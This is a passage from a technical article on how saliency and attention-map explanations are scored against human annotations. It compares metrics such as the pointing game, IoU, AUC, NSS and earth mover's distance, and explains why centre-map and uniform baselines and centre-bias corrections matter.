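Choe and colleagues argued that labels alone do not determine where the object is. Photographs of ducks often show more lake than feet, so a patch of water may be better evidence for the label "duck" than a patch of feet. Even a perfect estimate of how strongly each patch indicates a duck would then rank the water above the feet, and no threshold could include the feet and exclude the water. Researchers therefore need some pictures with known object positions to choose settings that produce good bounding boxes. Earlier papers had used such pictures in different ways and amounts, and some had chosen settings using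 scores on the test pictures.

The threshold for turning a heat map into a box was another problem. Several papers fixed it at 20% of the map's maximum. A method that flattens the map will get a bigger box at that threshold even if the map orders the pixels no better than before.

To compare the methods fairly, Choe and colleagues tuned them on images with known object positions, separate from the test images. They used ten images per class for ImageNet and about five for each of the 200 bird species. They tried 30 random settings for each of six methods (CAM and five successors) with three network designs on three datasets, which took about 9,000 hours of processor time. They also used the best threshold for each method.

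They added two baselines, the centre map and a network trained to separate the object from its background. They trained the network directly on the pictures that the six methods used only for tuning, and they call this few-shot learning because it uses so few examples per class. The network receives no class labels and doesn't learn to tell a duck from a goose, so its output is in effect a learned object mask.

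| Map | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre map | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM (2016) | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best of the six methods on that dataset | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Few-shot model | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

The ImageNet and bird scores are the percentage of pictures in which the box had an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with a human box. The OpenImages score measures how well the map ranks object pixels above the others, because that dataset has outlines instead of boxes. All scores are averages over the three network designs.

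With equal tuning, nearly all the progress since CAM disappeared, and the best later method was only 0.2 points ahead on average over the three datasets. The centre map reached more than three-quarters of CAM's score on every dataset, and on the bird photographs it beat 66% of the randomly chosen settings. Choe and colleagues suspect that this is because every picture in the bird dataset contains a bird, so the classifier can rely on the small parts that distinguish the species without learning what separates birds from their surroundings.

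Kuturin and colleagues describe weakly supervised localisation as "largely explained by a centre prior". This slightly overstates the case, since CAM beat the centre map by 9 to 13 points on each dataset. But a reader who saw only CAM's 68.8% on birds would not know that the centre map, which ignores the image, scored 59.7%.

With only one or two outlined pictures per class, the few-shot model beat CAM at locating objects on birds and OpenImages, although it needed eight to ten on ImageNet. The few-shot model cannot classify anything, so a high score for locating objects is weak evidence of how a classifier works. CAM's lower score also doesn't prove that it is a bad explanation, since a classifier that recognises species by their heads should have a map that covers only heads.

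### What later work found

The longer journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), averages over three overlap requirements instead of using only 0.5 and replaces boxes with outlines for the birds. It evaluates each model at the end of training rather than at its best point, which may have been due to chance. It also tunes the few-shot model on a fifth of its outlined pictures, which the earlier version did not do. The average scores became 50.5 for the centre map, 64.5 for CAM and 72.3 for the few-shot model. No later method beat CAM overall, and the few-shot model's lead over CAM fell from 11.9 points to 7.8.

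The journal version also tested saliency explanations on OpenImages. Plain gradients scored 54.8 and integrated gradients 57.5, compared with 60.5 for CAM and 46.7 for the centre map. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, scored 44.4 on average. It beat the centre map on two of the three network designs but fell well below it on the third.

Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that the public code of SAT, a method from 2023, still used the test pictures for tuning. They also object to tuning with boxes on other pictures, because someone who has only labels has no boxes for tuning, and anyone who does have boxes would do better to train on them. When they chose CAM's settings by classification accuracy alone, it found only 29.4% of the birds. The centre map had found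 59.7%, although it had the advantage of a threshold chosen on the test pictures.

One suggestion is to tune on boxes that existing software draws automatically. These can come from a region proposal network, which is trained on human-drawn boxes to find objects of any kind. The network produces several boxes per picture, and the peak of an ordinary classifier's heat map helps to choose between them. Tuning on these boxes worked nearly as well as tuning on human-drawn ones.

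The automatic boxes are a strong baseline. Their average intersection over union with human boxes was 71.2% on birds and 61.1% on ImageNet. Of the eight localisation methods that Murtaza and colleagues tested, only SAT did better on either dataset. The comparison is rough because the boxes and the methods were scored on different pictures.

There has been some progress since 2020. With settings and threshold chosen on separate pictures with human boxes, SAT scored 69.5 on ImageNet and 90.9 on birds, by the same measure as in the table above. The few-shot model reached 68.7 and 94.0 with one of its three network designs, so SAT has caught up on ImageNet but not quite on birds. The three methods that score around 90 on birds all use a transformer, a newer type of network. The few-shot model might improve with one too, so it would be worth retraining it with a transformer before crediting the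 methods themselves for the progress.

### Which baselines each claim requires

Kuturin and colleagues compare localisation scores with the strongest simple baseline for the data rather than with a random map, which is a sensible minimum. Which baselines to include depends on the claim. Each claim in this table needs the baselines in its own row and in all the rows above it.

| Claim about an explanation | Baseline maps it must beat |
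|---|---|
| Its weight lies where evidence usually is | Random values, uniform map |
| It locates evidence in this particular picture | Centre map, average-annotation map without this picture, human map of another picture |
| It does more than mark detail or whatever catches the eye | Edge map, image salience model (preferably a deep one) |
| It picks out the relevant object, not just any object | Masks of people, faces and objects, or a few-shot model |
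| It follows the question | Average-annotation map for similar questions, and the explanation's own map for a different question about the same picture |
| It reflects what the model used | No baseline map is enough; one must also alter the model and the evidence |

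## Scoring the overlap

Researchers have at least eight measures of how well an attention or saliency map matches the human evidence. The same map can score better than a uniform map on one measure and worse on another.

Divide a picture into a 4-by-4 grid, and suppose people marked the two middle cells of the right-hand column. There are four maps to score, each with a total weight of 1:

- The uniform map has 0.0625 on every cell.
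- The random point map has all its weight on one cell chosen at random.
- The centre map has 0.25 on each of the four middle cells.
- The learned map, which stands in for a good explanation, has 0.3 on each marked cell and spreads the other 0.4 evenly over the remaining 14.

In the formulas, n is the number of cells, m is the number that people marked, and a = m/n is the marked share of the picture, here 2/16 = 0.125. The weight on cell i is w(i).

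### The highest point and the brightest region

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the *pointing game*. A map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the named class, and a miss otherwise.

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

The hit rate is calculated for each class and then averaged over the classes, so that common objects don't dominate. Only the map's highest point affects the score. If the region that counts as a hit covers a fraction *a* of the image, a random point scores a hit with probability *a*, and so does the highest point of a map of random values.

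Zhang and colleagues added a 15-pixel margin around every object, because one method in their comparison produced maps only 7 pixels across the shorter side. *There and Back Again* (2020) uses the same margin. The margin also makes it easier to score by chance. An object of 50 by 50 pixels covers 1.3% of a 500-by-375 picture, but with the margin it covers 3.4%, so the chance score should be calculated from the enlarged region.

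Pointing at the centre of every picture does much better than chance. It scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC, where boxes mark the objects in photographs, and 27.7% on COCO, which has object outlines and more crowded scenes. The saliency method layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% on PASCAL VOC with one of the networks, slightly less than pointing at the centre.

A uniform map has no single highest point, so its score depends on how the software breaks ties. Choosing a tied cell at random gives an expected score of a. But *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) points out that Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, counts a hit if any tied pixel lies in the marked region. Under that rule, a uniform map scores 100%. The rule also affects real explanations, because methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP often give a whole patch of the picture the same value. Choosing one tied pixel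 at random instead removed most of these two methods' advantage.

A stricter version of the pointing game counts every point above a threshold as a hit or a miss. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses this version and reports near-zero accuracy for a random baseline. That is odd if the baseline gave each pixel an independent random value, because the fraction of above-threshold points inside a box should then roughly equal the fraction of the image the box covers.

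*Intersection over union* (IoU) also needs a threshold. The cells above it form a region A, which one compares with the marked region E.

IoU = (cells in both A and E) / (cells in A or E or both)

If every cell of a uniform map passes the threshold, the map selects the whole picture and its IoU is a. A map of random values that selects as many cells as people marked scores lower, at about a/(2 − a), which is roughly half of a when the marked region is small. The choice of threshold can affect the score more than the choice of map. The learned map selects exactly the two marked cells and scores 1 when the threshold is half the maximum, but it selects all 16 cells and scores 0.125 when the threshold is 5% of the maximum.

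### Measures that use the whole map

The *share of weight inside* the evidence needs no threshold.

share inside = sum of w(i) over the marked cells

Random points, random values and uniform maps all have an average score of *a*, and ties don't affect the score. The measure requires a map without negative values, so a method that produces them needs a rule for dropping them or taking their absolute values. A paper should report this rule because it can change the score.

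*Per-pixel average precision* depends only on how the map orders the cells. One goes through them from highest weight to lowest and, at each marked cell, records the precision (the share of cells so far that people marked).

average precision = (1/m) × sum of the precision at each marked cell

If tied cells enter the list together, a uniform map scores exactly a. If software puts them in random order, the expected score is higher, because a marked cell that happens to come early adds a lot. The difference is small on a 14-by-14 grid with 26 marked cells (0.154 with random order, 0.133 with ties kept together) but larger on the 4-by-4 grid (0.26 and 0.125). The explanation and the baselines therefore need the same rule for ties.

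*AUC* is the area under the curve that plots, for every possible threshold, the share of marked cells above the threshold against the share of unmarked cells above it. An equivalent definition that is easier to work with is the share of all pairs of one marked and one unmarked cell in which the marked cell has the higher weight.

AUC = (pairs won by the marked cell + ½ × tied pairs) / (m × (n − m))

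A uniform map scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie, and a random point scores 0.5 on average. These chance scores don't depend on how much of the picture people marked. The centre map in the example scores lower, at 5/14 or 0.36, because each marked cell ranks below the four middle cells and ties with the other ten unmarked ones.

Ties can also come from saving a map as an ordinary image file with 256 levels of brightness. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, measured the effect on six models that predict where people look. The best model, DeepGaze II, lost 0.004 of its AUC of 0.884, almost a third of its lead over the next model, because large areas of small values all became the same level. When they first stretched the values so that every level was equally common, the loss fell to 0.00004. (Shuffled AUC is a variant that corrects for people's tendency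 to look at the centre, as does information gain over a centre map.)

*Normalised scanpath saliency* (NSS) comes from eye tracking. It rescales the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages it over the points where people looked or the cells they marked.

NSS = (1/m) × sum of (w(i) − mean) / (standard deviation) over the marked cells

A score of 1 means that the marked cells average one standard deviation above the map's mean. A random point scores 0 on average. A uniform map has a standard deviation of 0, so the formula divides zero by zero, and software has to set the score to 0 by convention.

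When the evidence is a marked region covering a fraction a of the picture, NSS is the Pearson correlation between the map and the region, multiplied by √((1 − a)/a). The highest possible score is therefore 2.65 if people marked an eighth of the picture and only 1 if they marked half. Comparing NSS across datasets with regions of different sizes is therefore misleading.

*Rank correlation* replaces the values in both maps by their ranks and correlates the ranks.

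rank correlation = covariance of the ranks / (product of their standard deviations)

A random point or random values score 0 on average. All cells in a uniform map are tied, so its score is undefined if tied cells share their average rank, and 0 on average if random numbers break the ties. Random tie-breaking also lowers the scores of good maps a lot. In the example, the learned map scores 1 with shared ranks but only about 0.33 with random tie-breaking on both sides.

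All the measures so far compare maps cell by cell, so weight just outside the evidence scores no better than weight on the far side of the picture. *Earth mover's distance* (EMD) accounts for how far the weight must be moved to match the evidence.

EMD = the smallest possible sum of f(i,j) × d(i,j) over all pairs of cells

Here f(i,j) is the weight moved from cell i to cell j, and d(i,j) is the distance between them. The amounts leaving each cell must add up to its weight in the map, and the amounts arriving must add up to its weight in the human evidence, scaled to a total of 1. EMD has no fixed chance score because its value depends on the grid and on where the evidence lies. Ties don't cause problems for EMD.

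### The four maps scored

City-block distance counts steps along rows and columns. For the uniform map, weight in the top half of the grid moves to the upper marked cell, and weight in the bottom half moves to the lower one. The average horizontal distance is (3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.5 and the average vertical distance is 0.5, so the EMD is 2.0. For a random point, half the weight has to move to each marked cell, which raises the average vertical distance to 1.0 and the EMD to 2.5.

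| Measure | Uniform | Random point (expected) | Centre | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| IoU (threshold at half the maximum) | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of weight inside | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average precision | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.125 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 1 |
| NSS | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 2.65 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 | −0.22 | 1 |
| EMD (lower is better) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.91 |

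The pointing game picks one tied cell at random. Average precision adds tied cells to the ranked list together, and rank correlation gives them the same rank. The uniform map scores 0 on NSS and rank correlation by convention.

The centre map has no weight on the evidence, and it scores below the uniform map on six of the eight measures. The two maps tie on average precision, because in both of them the marked cells enter the ranked list with the last group of ties. The centre map does clearly better on EMD, at 1.5 against 2.0, because two of its cells are right next to the marked ones and the other two are only one step further away. This near miss deserves some credit if the claim is that the map points to roughly the right part of the picture, but none if the claim is that it marks the evidence.

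The learned map gets the highest possible score on six measures even though 40% of its weight lies outside the human evidence. Only earth mover's distance (EMD) and the share of weight inside the evidence reflect that 40%.

### Why random points do badly on EMD

The random point map's poor EMD is not peculiar to this example. Take any two maps and the cheapest plan for moving each of them to the evidence. To move the average of the two maps, one can carry out half of each plan. That costs the average of the two distances, and there may be an even cheaper plan. Therefore

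EMD of the average map ≤ average of the two EMDs.

This property is called convexity, and the same argument works for any number of maps. The uniform map is the average of all n possible point maps. So whatever people marked, a random point map cannot score better on average than the uniform map.

How much worse random points score than the uniform map depends on how spread out the evidence is. If people marked a single cell, all the weight has to move there, so the two baselines tie on average. If they marked the whole 4-by-4 grid, the uniform map would score a perfect 0, while a random point would still average 2.5. A paper that compares its EMD only with random points therefore uses the baseline that is easier to beat.

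Convexity also favours maps that compromise between locations. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) found in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* that when people look at several places, a map with its weight between those places can have a better EMD than a map that gets some of them exactly right. For example, suppose the evidence is split equally among the corners of a square with sides four cells long, and distance is measured in a straight line. A map with all its weight on one corner has an EMD of 3.41, while a map with all its weight in the empty centre has a better EMD of 2.83.

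### Reading a published comparison

Park and colleagues used both EMD and rank correlation, and their results show why the choice of baseline matters. Their model has two parts. The answering model predicts the answer to a question, or the activity in a photograph, and produces an attention map. The explanation model also receives that answer and produces a second map while writing a justification. Neither part was trained on people's outlines.

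They shrank all maps to 14 by 14 cells and compared them with the human maps in VQA-X, ACT-X and VQA-HAT.

| Map | EMD, VQA-X | EMD, ACT-X | Rank correlation, VQA-X | Rank correlation, ACT-X | Rank correlation, VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random point | 6.71 | 6.59 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Uniform | 3.60 | 3.25 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Answering model | 2.77 | 4.78 | 0.221 | 0.010 | 0.223 |
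| Explanation model | 2.64 | 2.54 | 0.342 | 0.393 | 0.396 |

On VQA-X, both models have less than half the EMD of random points, but a uniform map achieves most of that reduction without using any information. Compared with the uniform map, the answering model reduces the distance by 23% and the explanation model by 27%. The two models differ little in EMD, but the explanation model scores much higher on rank correlation.

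On ACT-X, the baselines change the conclusion. The answering model's score of 4.78 is clearly better than a random point's but much worse than a uniform map's. Its rank correlation of 0.010 means that its ranking of cells was almost unrelated to the outlines. A map unrelated to the evidence tends to score near the uniform map if it is spread out and near a random point if it is concentrated. The model's score is about halfway between, so its attention was most likely fairly concentrated in places that people didn't mark. It probably didn't avoid the outlines systematically, since that would have produced a clearly negative rank correlation.

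Both baselines score near zero on rank correlation because random tie-breaking gives each an arbitrary order. A positive score is therefore better than chance, but Park and colleagues did not include a centre map, which would also score above zero if the outlines tend towards the middle. In the small example, a centre map beats the uniform map on EMD without overlapping the evidence.

Park and colleagues conclude that learning to write justifications improves pointing. The comparison between their two models supports this better than the comparison with the baselines, because both models worked on the same pictures. But the explanation model also receives the answer as an input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written justifications.

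The EMDs are not comparable with those from other grids. The baselines in *Attentive Explanations* have higher EMDs mostly because that paper used 20 cells per side instead of 14. Dividing each EMD by the number of cells per side would put both sets on roughly the same scale.

### Why measures rank the same maps differently

Zhang and colleagues report a clear reversal in the ranking of two saliency methods. Their basic method passes the score for a class backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that contributed positively. A contrastive version subtracts, for example, the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which removes what the two share.

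With the same network design, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, and the basic version scored 79.3%. When Zhang and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around the main object in ImageNet pictures, requiring an IoU of at least 0.5, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% of pictures and the basic version on 38.7%. The two tests use different pictures, but Zhang and colleagues argue convincingly that the results reversed because the contrastive map usually covers only the most distinctive part of the object, such as the head. A point on the head counts as a hit in the pointing game, but a box based on the head alone is a poor match for the whole animal.

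Bylinskii and colleagues studied such differences systematically, using the gaze of 39 people who looked at 300 photographs for two seconds each. They scored several simple maps on eight measures. The table includes two measures not yet described. Pearson correlation compares the values in the two maps without converting them to ranks. Histogram intersection takes the smaller of the two weights at each pixel and adds these up, so identical maps score 1.

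| Map | AUC | NSS | Pearson correlation | Histogram intersection | EMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 6.35 |
| Gaze map from another picture | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 4.59 |
| Centre map | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 3.72 |
| One viewer's gaze map | 0.80 | 1.65 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 3.48 |
| Estimated human ceiling | 0.92 | 3.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

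The centre map covers 67% of the distance from chance to the ceiling on AUC, 41% on EMD, 38% on Pearson correlation, 28% on NSS and 18% on histogram intersection. Depending on the measure, a paper could describe the same map as two-thirds of the way to human performance or less than a fifth. This is a good reason to print the baseline's score next to the explanation's instead of relying on intuition about what counts as a high AUC.

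The ranking of the maps also depends on the measure. One viewer's map does better than the centre map on four of the five measures but worse on histogram intersection. A single viewer looks at only a few places, so the map is empty in many places where the other viewers looked, and places where either map is empty add nothing to the histogram intersection score. The centre map covers more of those places, though with low values.

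To measure how missing evidence affects each metric, Bylinskii and colleagues set a random half of the brighter pixels in the human maps to zero. The resulting loss, as a share of the distance between the ceiling and chance, was 61% for histogram intersection, 36% for AUC, 34% for NSS, 30% for Pearson correlation and only 3% for EMD. EMD changed so little because the gaps were scattered and weight had to move only a short distance from neighbouring pixels to fill them. A map that missed a whole object on the far side of the picture would lose much more under EMD.

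Weight in the wrong place also affects some metrics more than others. AUC depends on how the pixels rank by value, so low values spread over the rest of the picture barely reduce it as long as they stay below the values on the evidence. They can still lower NSS, because they change the mean and standard deviation that NSS uses to rescale the map. Bylinskii and colleagues found that Pearson correlation and NSS penalise missing and misplaced weight about equally, which is one reason they recommend these two metrics for general comparisons of gaze models.

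When researchers compare real models instead of simple baselines, the measures often give similar rankings. Across the models on a public gaze benchmark, Bylinskii and colleagues found correlations of 0.76 to 0.98 between the rankings by AUC, NSS, Pearson correlation, histogram intersection and EMD. They attribute much of the remaining disagreement to how blurred the maps are, how strongly the maps favour the centre and how their values are scaled. Christian and colleagues scored their four captioning models on five further measures, and the rankings largely matched (an average Kendall correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the same order).

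Measures can agree with each other because they share a fault. Two of the four captioning models produced almost flat attention maps, spread over the equivalent of 195 of the 196 cells. People's gaze covered the equivalent of 18 cells in one task and 26 in the other. Yet the flat maps reached 81% to 89% of the human ceiling on rank correlation, higher than the more concentrated maps from the other two models. Rank correlation is unaffected by the size of the differences between cells. NSS and Pearson correlation don't reveal the flatness either, because both rescale the map, which magnifies tiny differences.

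The share of weight inside the region where people looked would have shown how flat these maps are. They are so close to uniform that the share of their weight in any region can exceed that region's share of the picture by at most about five or six percentage points. The maps rank the cells in an order fairly similar to the human one, but it would be wrong to say that these models concentrated their attention where people looked.

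### Each measure has its own best map

Even someone who knew exactly how likely people were to look at each pixel could not draw one map that wins on every measure. Kümmerer and colleagues showed this by inventing such a set of probabilities, drawing 1,000 sets of 100 simulated gaze points from it, and working out the best map for each measure:

- For AUC, the best guess in any pair of pixels is the one where people are more likely to look. Any map that puts the pixels in the right order is therefore optimal, whatever its values.
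- For NSS, the expected score is the sum over all pixels of the probability times the rescaled map value. This is largest when the map is proportional to the probabilities.
- For Pearson correlation, researchers usually blur the gaze points into a smooth human map first. The best map is then, very nearly, the probabilities with the same blur.

A map made for AUC scored 0.897 on AUC but only 1.37 on NSS and 0.68 on Pearson correlation. A map made for Pearson correlation scored 0.892, 2.02 and 0.94 on the same three metrics. Both maps came from the same probabilities, so the difference in scores doesn't reflect better prediction of where people look.

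The effect is large enough to reverse a comparison of real gaze models. DeepGaze II was the best of the six models that Kümmerer and colleagues tested, and AIM had the lowest AUC. When DeepGaze II used a map made for AUC, it scored 1.33 on NSS, below the 1.50 that AIM scored with a map made for NSS. With a map made for NSS, DeepGaze II scored 2.49. When every model used the map made for each measure, all the measures ranked the models in the same order.

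The same reasoning applies to measures that Kümmerer and colleagues did not cover. For the pointing game, only the highest point has to be right. The share of weight inside is a weighted sum, so the best strategy is to put all the weight on the single cell that people are most likely to mark. Sharpening a map whose high values are already in the right place therefore raises this share. Squaring the learned map's weights and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the share inside from 0.60 to 0.94 and improves the EMD from 0.91 to 0.14. AUC, average precision and rank correlation don't change, because the order of the cells stays the same.

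This matters for saliency explanations because the scale of their values is often arbitrary. Some software squares gradients and some takes absolute values, and a user may not know which. If an explanation scores higher than the baseline on the share of weight inside, one should check that this isn't only because it is sharper. One way is to replace the baseline's highest value with the explanation's highest value, its second highest with the explanation's second highest, and so on. The two maps are then equally concentrated, and any difference in score comes from where the weight lies.

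Fitting each map to each measure, as Kümmerer and colleagues did for gaze models, is harder to justify for explanations. They used a fitted curve to convert each older model's values into probabilities and added a preference for the centre. These adjustments make a gaze model better at its purpose, which is to predict where people look. Adding a centre preference to an explanation would raise its score against human evidence but make it a worse description of the model it is supposed to explain. Adjusting the scale or blur on separate pictures is easier to justify, provided the baselines get the same treatment.

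### Which measure suits which claim

| Claim about the map | Suitable measure | Score of a uniform map |
|---|---|---|
| Its highest point is on the evidence | Pointing game | a, with random tie-breaking |
| It outlines the evidence | IoU, with the threshold chosen on other pictures | a, if every cell passes |
| Most of its weight is on the evidence | Share of weight inside | a |
| It ranks evidence above the rest of the picture | AUC, or average precision if the evidence is small | 0.5 for AUC, a for average precision |
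| It is well above its own average where people looked | NSS | 0, by convention |
| It orders the regions as people do | Rank correlation | 0, with random tie-breaking |
| It comes close to the evidence, even if it misses | EMD | depends on the evidence and the grid |

AUC and average precision both depend on the order of the cells, but they can differ widely when people marked few cells. Suppose people marked 10 cells out of 1,000, and the map ranks 50 unmarked cells above all ten. The AUC is 0.95, because each marked cell still ranks above 940 of the 990 unmarked ones. Average precision is only 0.10, because the 50 brightest cells are all unmarked. The more relevant score depends on how people will use the map. Average precision is better suited to a doctor who looks only at the brightest spots on a scan, because the doctor needs those spots to be right.

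Rank correlation suits human evidence with many levels, such as gaze or the VQA-HAT maps. It works poorly for a single outline, because all the marked cells tie with each other, as do all the unmarked ones, and the result depends heavily on how the software breaks those ties. AUC avoids this problem because it only compares marked cells with unmarked ones.

EMD is most useful when the evidence is slightly misplaced, for example by an eye tracker that was off by a few pixels, because other measures can then score a near miss as a complete failure. But EMD also gives credit to maps that stay near the centre without locating the evidence. Its scores therefore need to be compared with those of a uniform map and a centre map, and preferably reported with a second measure that gives no credit for near misses.

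## Removing the effects of central position and image salience

A map can beat the centre map and still get most of its score from favouring the middle. An explanation that combines a strong preference for the middle with a little information about the picture will score slightly higher than the centre map, but the raw score doesn't show how little that information contributed. Measuring its contribution requires removing the effect of position from the score. The effect of image salience has to be removed for the same reason.

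Photographers' habits only partly explain why people favour the middle of an image. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (2016) adds that viewers take in the most by looking at the centre of a frame, and *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) mentions the eyes' starting position. Workers made the VQA-HAT maps with a mouse, but Das and colleagues suggest that these maps also favour the centre because the question writers were looking at the pictures and so tended to ask about prominent objects in the middle.

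### The 2016 comparison

Das and colleagues compared human attention maps with those of two question-answering models of the time. SAN-2 has two layers of attention, and HieCoAtt produces three maps, one each from the words, the phrases and the whole question. The baselines were a random map and the output of Judd and colleagues' gaze classifier, which does not receive the question. The scores are rank correlations with the human maps, averaged over the 1,374 questions in the validation set.

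| Map | All human maps | After dropping maps that correlate positively with the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | not reported |
| SAN-2 | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| HieCoAtt, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| HieCoAtt, question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Centre map | 0.458 | 0 or below, by construction |
| Judd salience | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |

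On the full set, Judd salience scored nearly twice as high as the best attention map. Das and colleagues concluded that the models' attention did not seem to fall on the same regions as people's. But the centre map also scored far higher than the attention maps, and its rank correlation with the Judd map was 0.877. The Judd map's lead over the models could therefore come mostly from central position.

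### What happens when the central cases go

To remove the centre bias, Das and colleagues dropped every human map that had a positive rank correlation with the centre map. All four attention maps now beat Judd salience (last column of the table). Das and colleagues concluded that, without the centre bias, attention trained on the questions matches people better than general salience does.

I don't think this step can support that conclusion. It keeps only cases where people's evidence lies away from the centre, so a centre map must score zero or below, and any map that resembles it will tend to score lower too. The Judd map could contain plenty of information about the pictures and still score below zero.

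A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Split the Judd map into a part proportional to the centre map and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Then

Judd's score = 0.877 × (centre map's score) + 0.480 × (remainder's score),

where 0.480 is √(1 − 0.877²). On the full set, the remainder must score about 0.20 to give Judd's total of 0.497. If it scored just as well on the retained cases, Judd's total would still drop to −0.063 as long as the centre map scored −0.18 there. So the Judd map could have lost none of its information beyond position.

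The retained cases also have a positional pattern, since the evidence tends to lie away from the middle. By the same calculation, an inverted centre map, darkest in the middle and brightest at the corners, would score about 0.18, well above the best attention map's 0.114. Even if the remainder of the Judd map were worthless on these cases, the inverted map would score 0.07 and beat three of the four attention maps. Das and colleagues did not include such a baseline.

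The retained set is probably small, too. Its standard errors are two to three times those for the full set, which suggests that about 150 to 300 of the 1,374 questions remained.

### Partial correlation

*Partial correlation* keeps all the pictures. It measures how well two maps agree after one subtracts from each whatever the centre map predicts. Write M for the model's map, H for the human map and C for the centre map. Then

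partial correlation = (r(MH) − r(MC) × r(HC)) / √((1 − r(MC)²) × (1 − r(HC)²)),

where r(MH) is the ordinary correlation between M and H, and so on. For rank correlation, one first replaces the values in all three maps by their ranks.

For the Judd map, the averages from Das and colleagues give

(0.497 − 0.877 × 0.458) / √((1 − 0.877²) × (1 − 0.458²)) = 0.095 / 0.427 = 0.22.

Once corrected for the centre map, the Judd map still agrees somewhat with people, but its score is less than half the raw score. The human ceiling (the agreement between two people) needs the same correction, which lowers it from 0.623 to about 0.52. The Judd map's score therefore falls from 80% of the human ceiling to about 43%.

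These figures are approximate because they are calculated from correlations that Das and colleagues had already averaged over pictures. The proper method is to calculate the partial correlation for each picture and then average the results.

The attention maps are harder to correct, because Das and colleagues don't report how strongly the maps correlate with the centre map. The question-level HieCoAtt map would beat Judd's 0.22 only if its correlation with the centre were below about 0.15. If its information beyond position was also equally good in both sets, its drop from 0.264 to 0.114 suggests a correlation nearer 0.23, which would give it a partial correlation of about 0.18. So the Judd map may well have stayed ahead after a fairer correction, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell.

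One can remove the effect of image salience in the same way, by predicting the ranks in the human map from the ranks in both the centre map and a salience map, doing the same for the explanation, and correlating the residuals. Both baselines should be included because salience maps differ a lot in how central they are. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* divides pictures into cells and correlates each cell's salience with its distance from the centre. Depending on how distance is measured, the correlations range from −0.78 to −0.86 for the salience model GBVS, but only from −0.27 to −0.37 for another model, AWS. A statistical model that includes only GBVS could therefore find a significant effect of salience even if only position affected where people looked. To address this, the paper includes both distance and salience as predictors.

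Partial correlation removes only the effects that the control map captures, so an average of human annotations that excludes the scored image is usually a better control than a centered round blob.

### Shuffled AUC

Ordinary AUC compares marked cells with unmarked cells in the same picture. *Shuffled AUC* compares them with cells that people marked in other pictures:

shuffled AUC = (pairs won by the cell marked in this picture + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

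Both cells in a pair take their values from the map under test. Evidence in other pictures is also mostly central, so a map that favors the center raises the values of both cells. Any map that is identical for every picture scores 0.5 on average, because the two groups of cells have the same distribution over the grid across the dataset.

In the gaze data from Bylinskii and colleagues, the centre map scored 0.78 on ordinary AUC and one viewer's gaze map scored 0.80. The human ceiling was 0.92, so these scores are 67% and 71% of the way from chance to the ceiling. On shuffled AUC, where the ceiling was 0.81, the two maps scored 0.51 and 0.64, which is 3% and 45% of the way.

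Ordinary AUC is still used without a centre map for comparison. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) asked GPT-4o and three other models to predict where people would look in 33 pictures. The maps came from coordinates that the models wrote out, not from their attention weights, and the prompt asked for a mild centre bias. The AUCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.84 and were compared only with a chance level of 0.5. The centre map scored 0.78 in Bylinskii and colleagues' work, which is close enough to make the missing baseline a serious gap, although that score is only a rough guide because the pictures and the definition of a marked pixel differ.

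Shuffled AUC penalises maps that correctly favour the middle. Kümmerer and colleagues proved that the best map for shuffled AUC is the probability that people look at each place in a picture, divided by the average probability for that place across pictures. For example, suppose that each middle square of the grid receives 2% of the marks across a dataset, and each outer square 0.44%. In one picture, a mark has a 10% chance of landing on a particular middle square and a 4% chance of landing on a particular outer square. The ratios are 5 for the middle square and about 9 for the outer one. The best map therefore ranks the outer square higher, although people mark the middle square two and a half times as often.

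*Deep Gaze I* (2014) makes two maps from the same gaze model, one that includes the preference for the centre, for ordinary AUC, and one that leaves it out, for shuffled AUC. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* points out that shuffled AUC can favour maps biased towards the edges and doesn't adjust for where the comparison cells lie relative to the evidence. If the evidence in a picture is central, many comparison cells will land on or beside it, and even a very good map can't rank the evidence clearly above them.

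### Information gain over a centre map

*Information gain* measures how much more weight a map puts on the marked places than the centre map does:

information gain = (1/N) × sum of (log₂ M(i) − log₂ C(i)) over the N marks.

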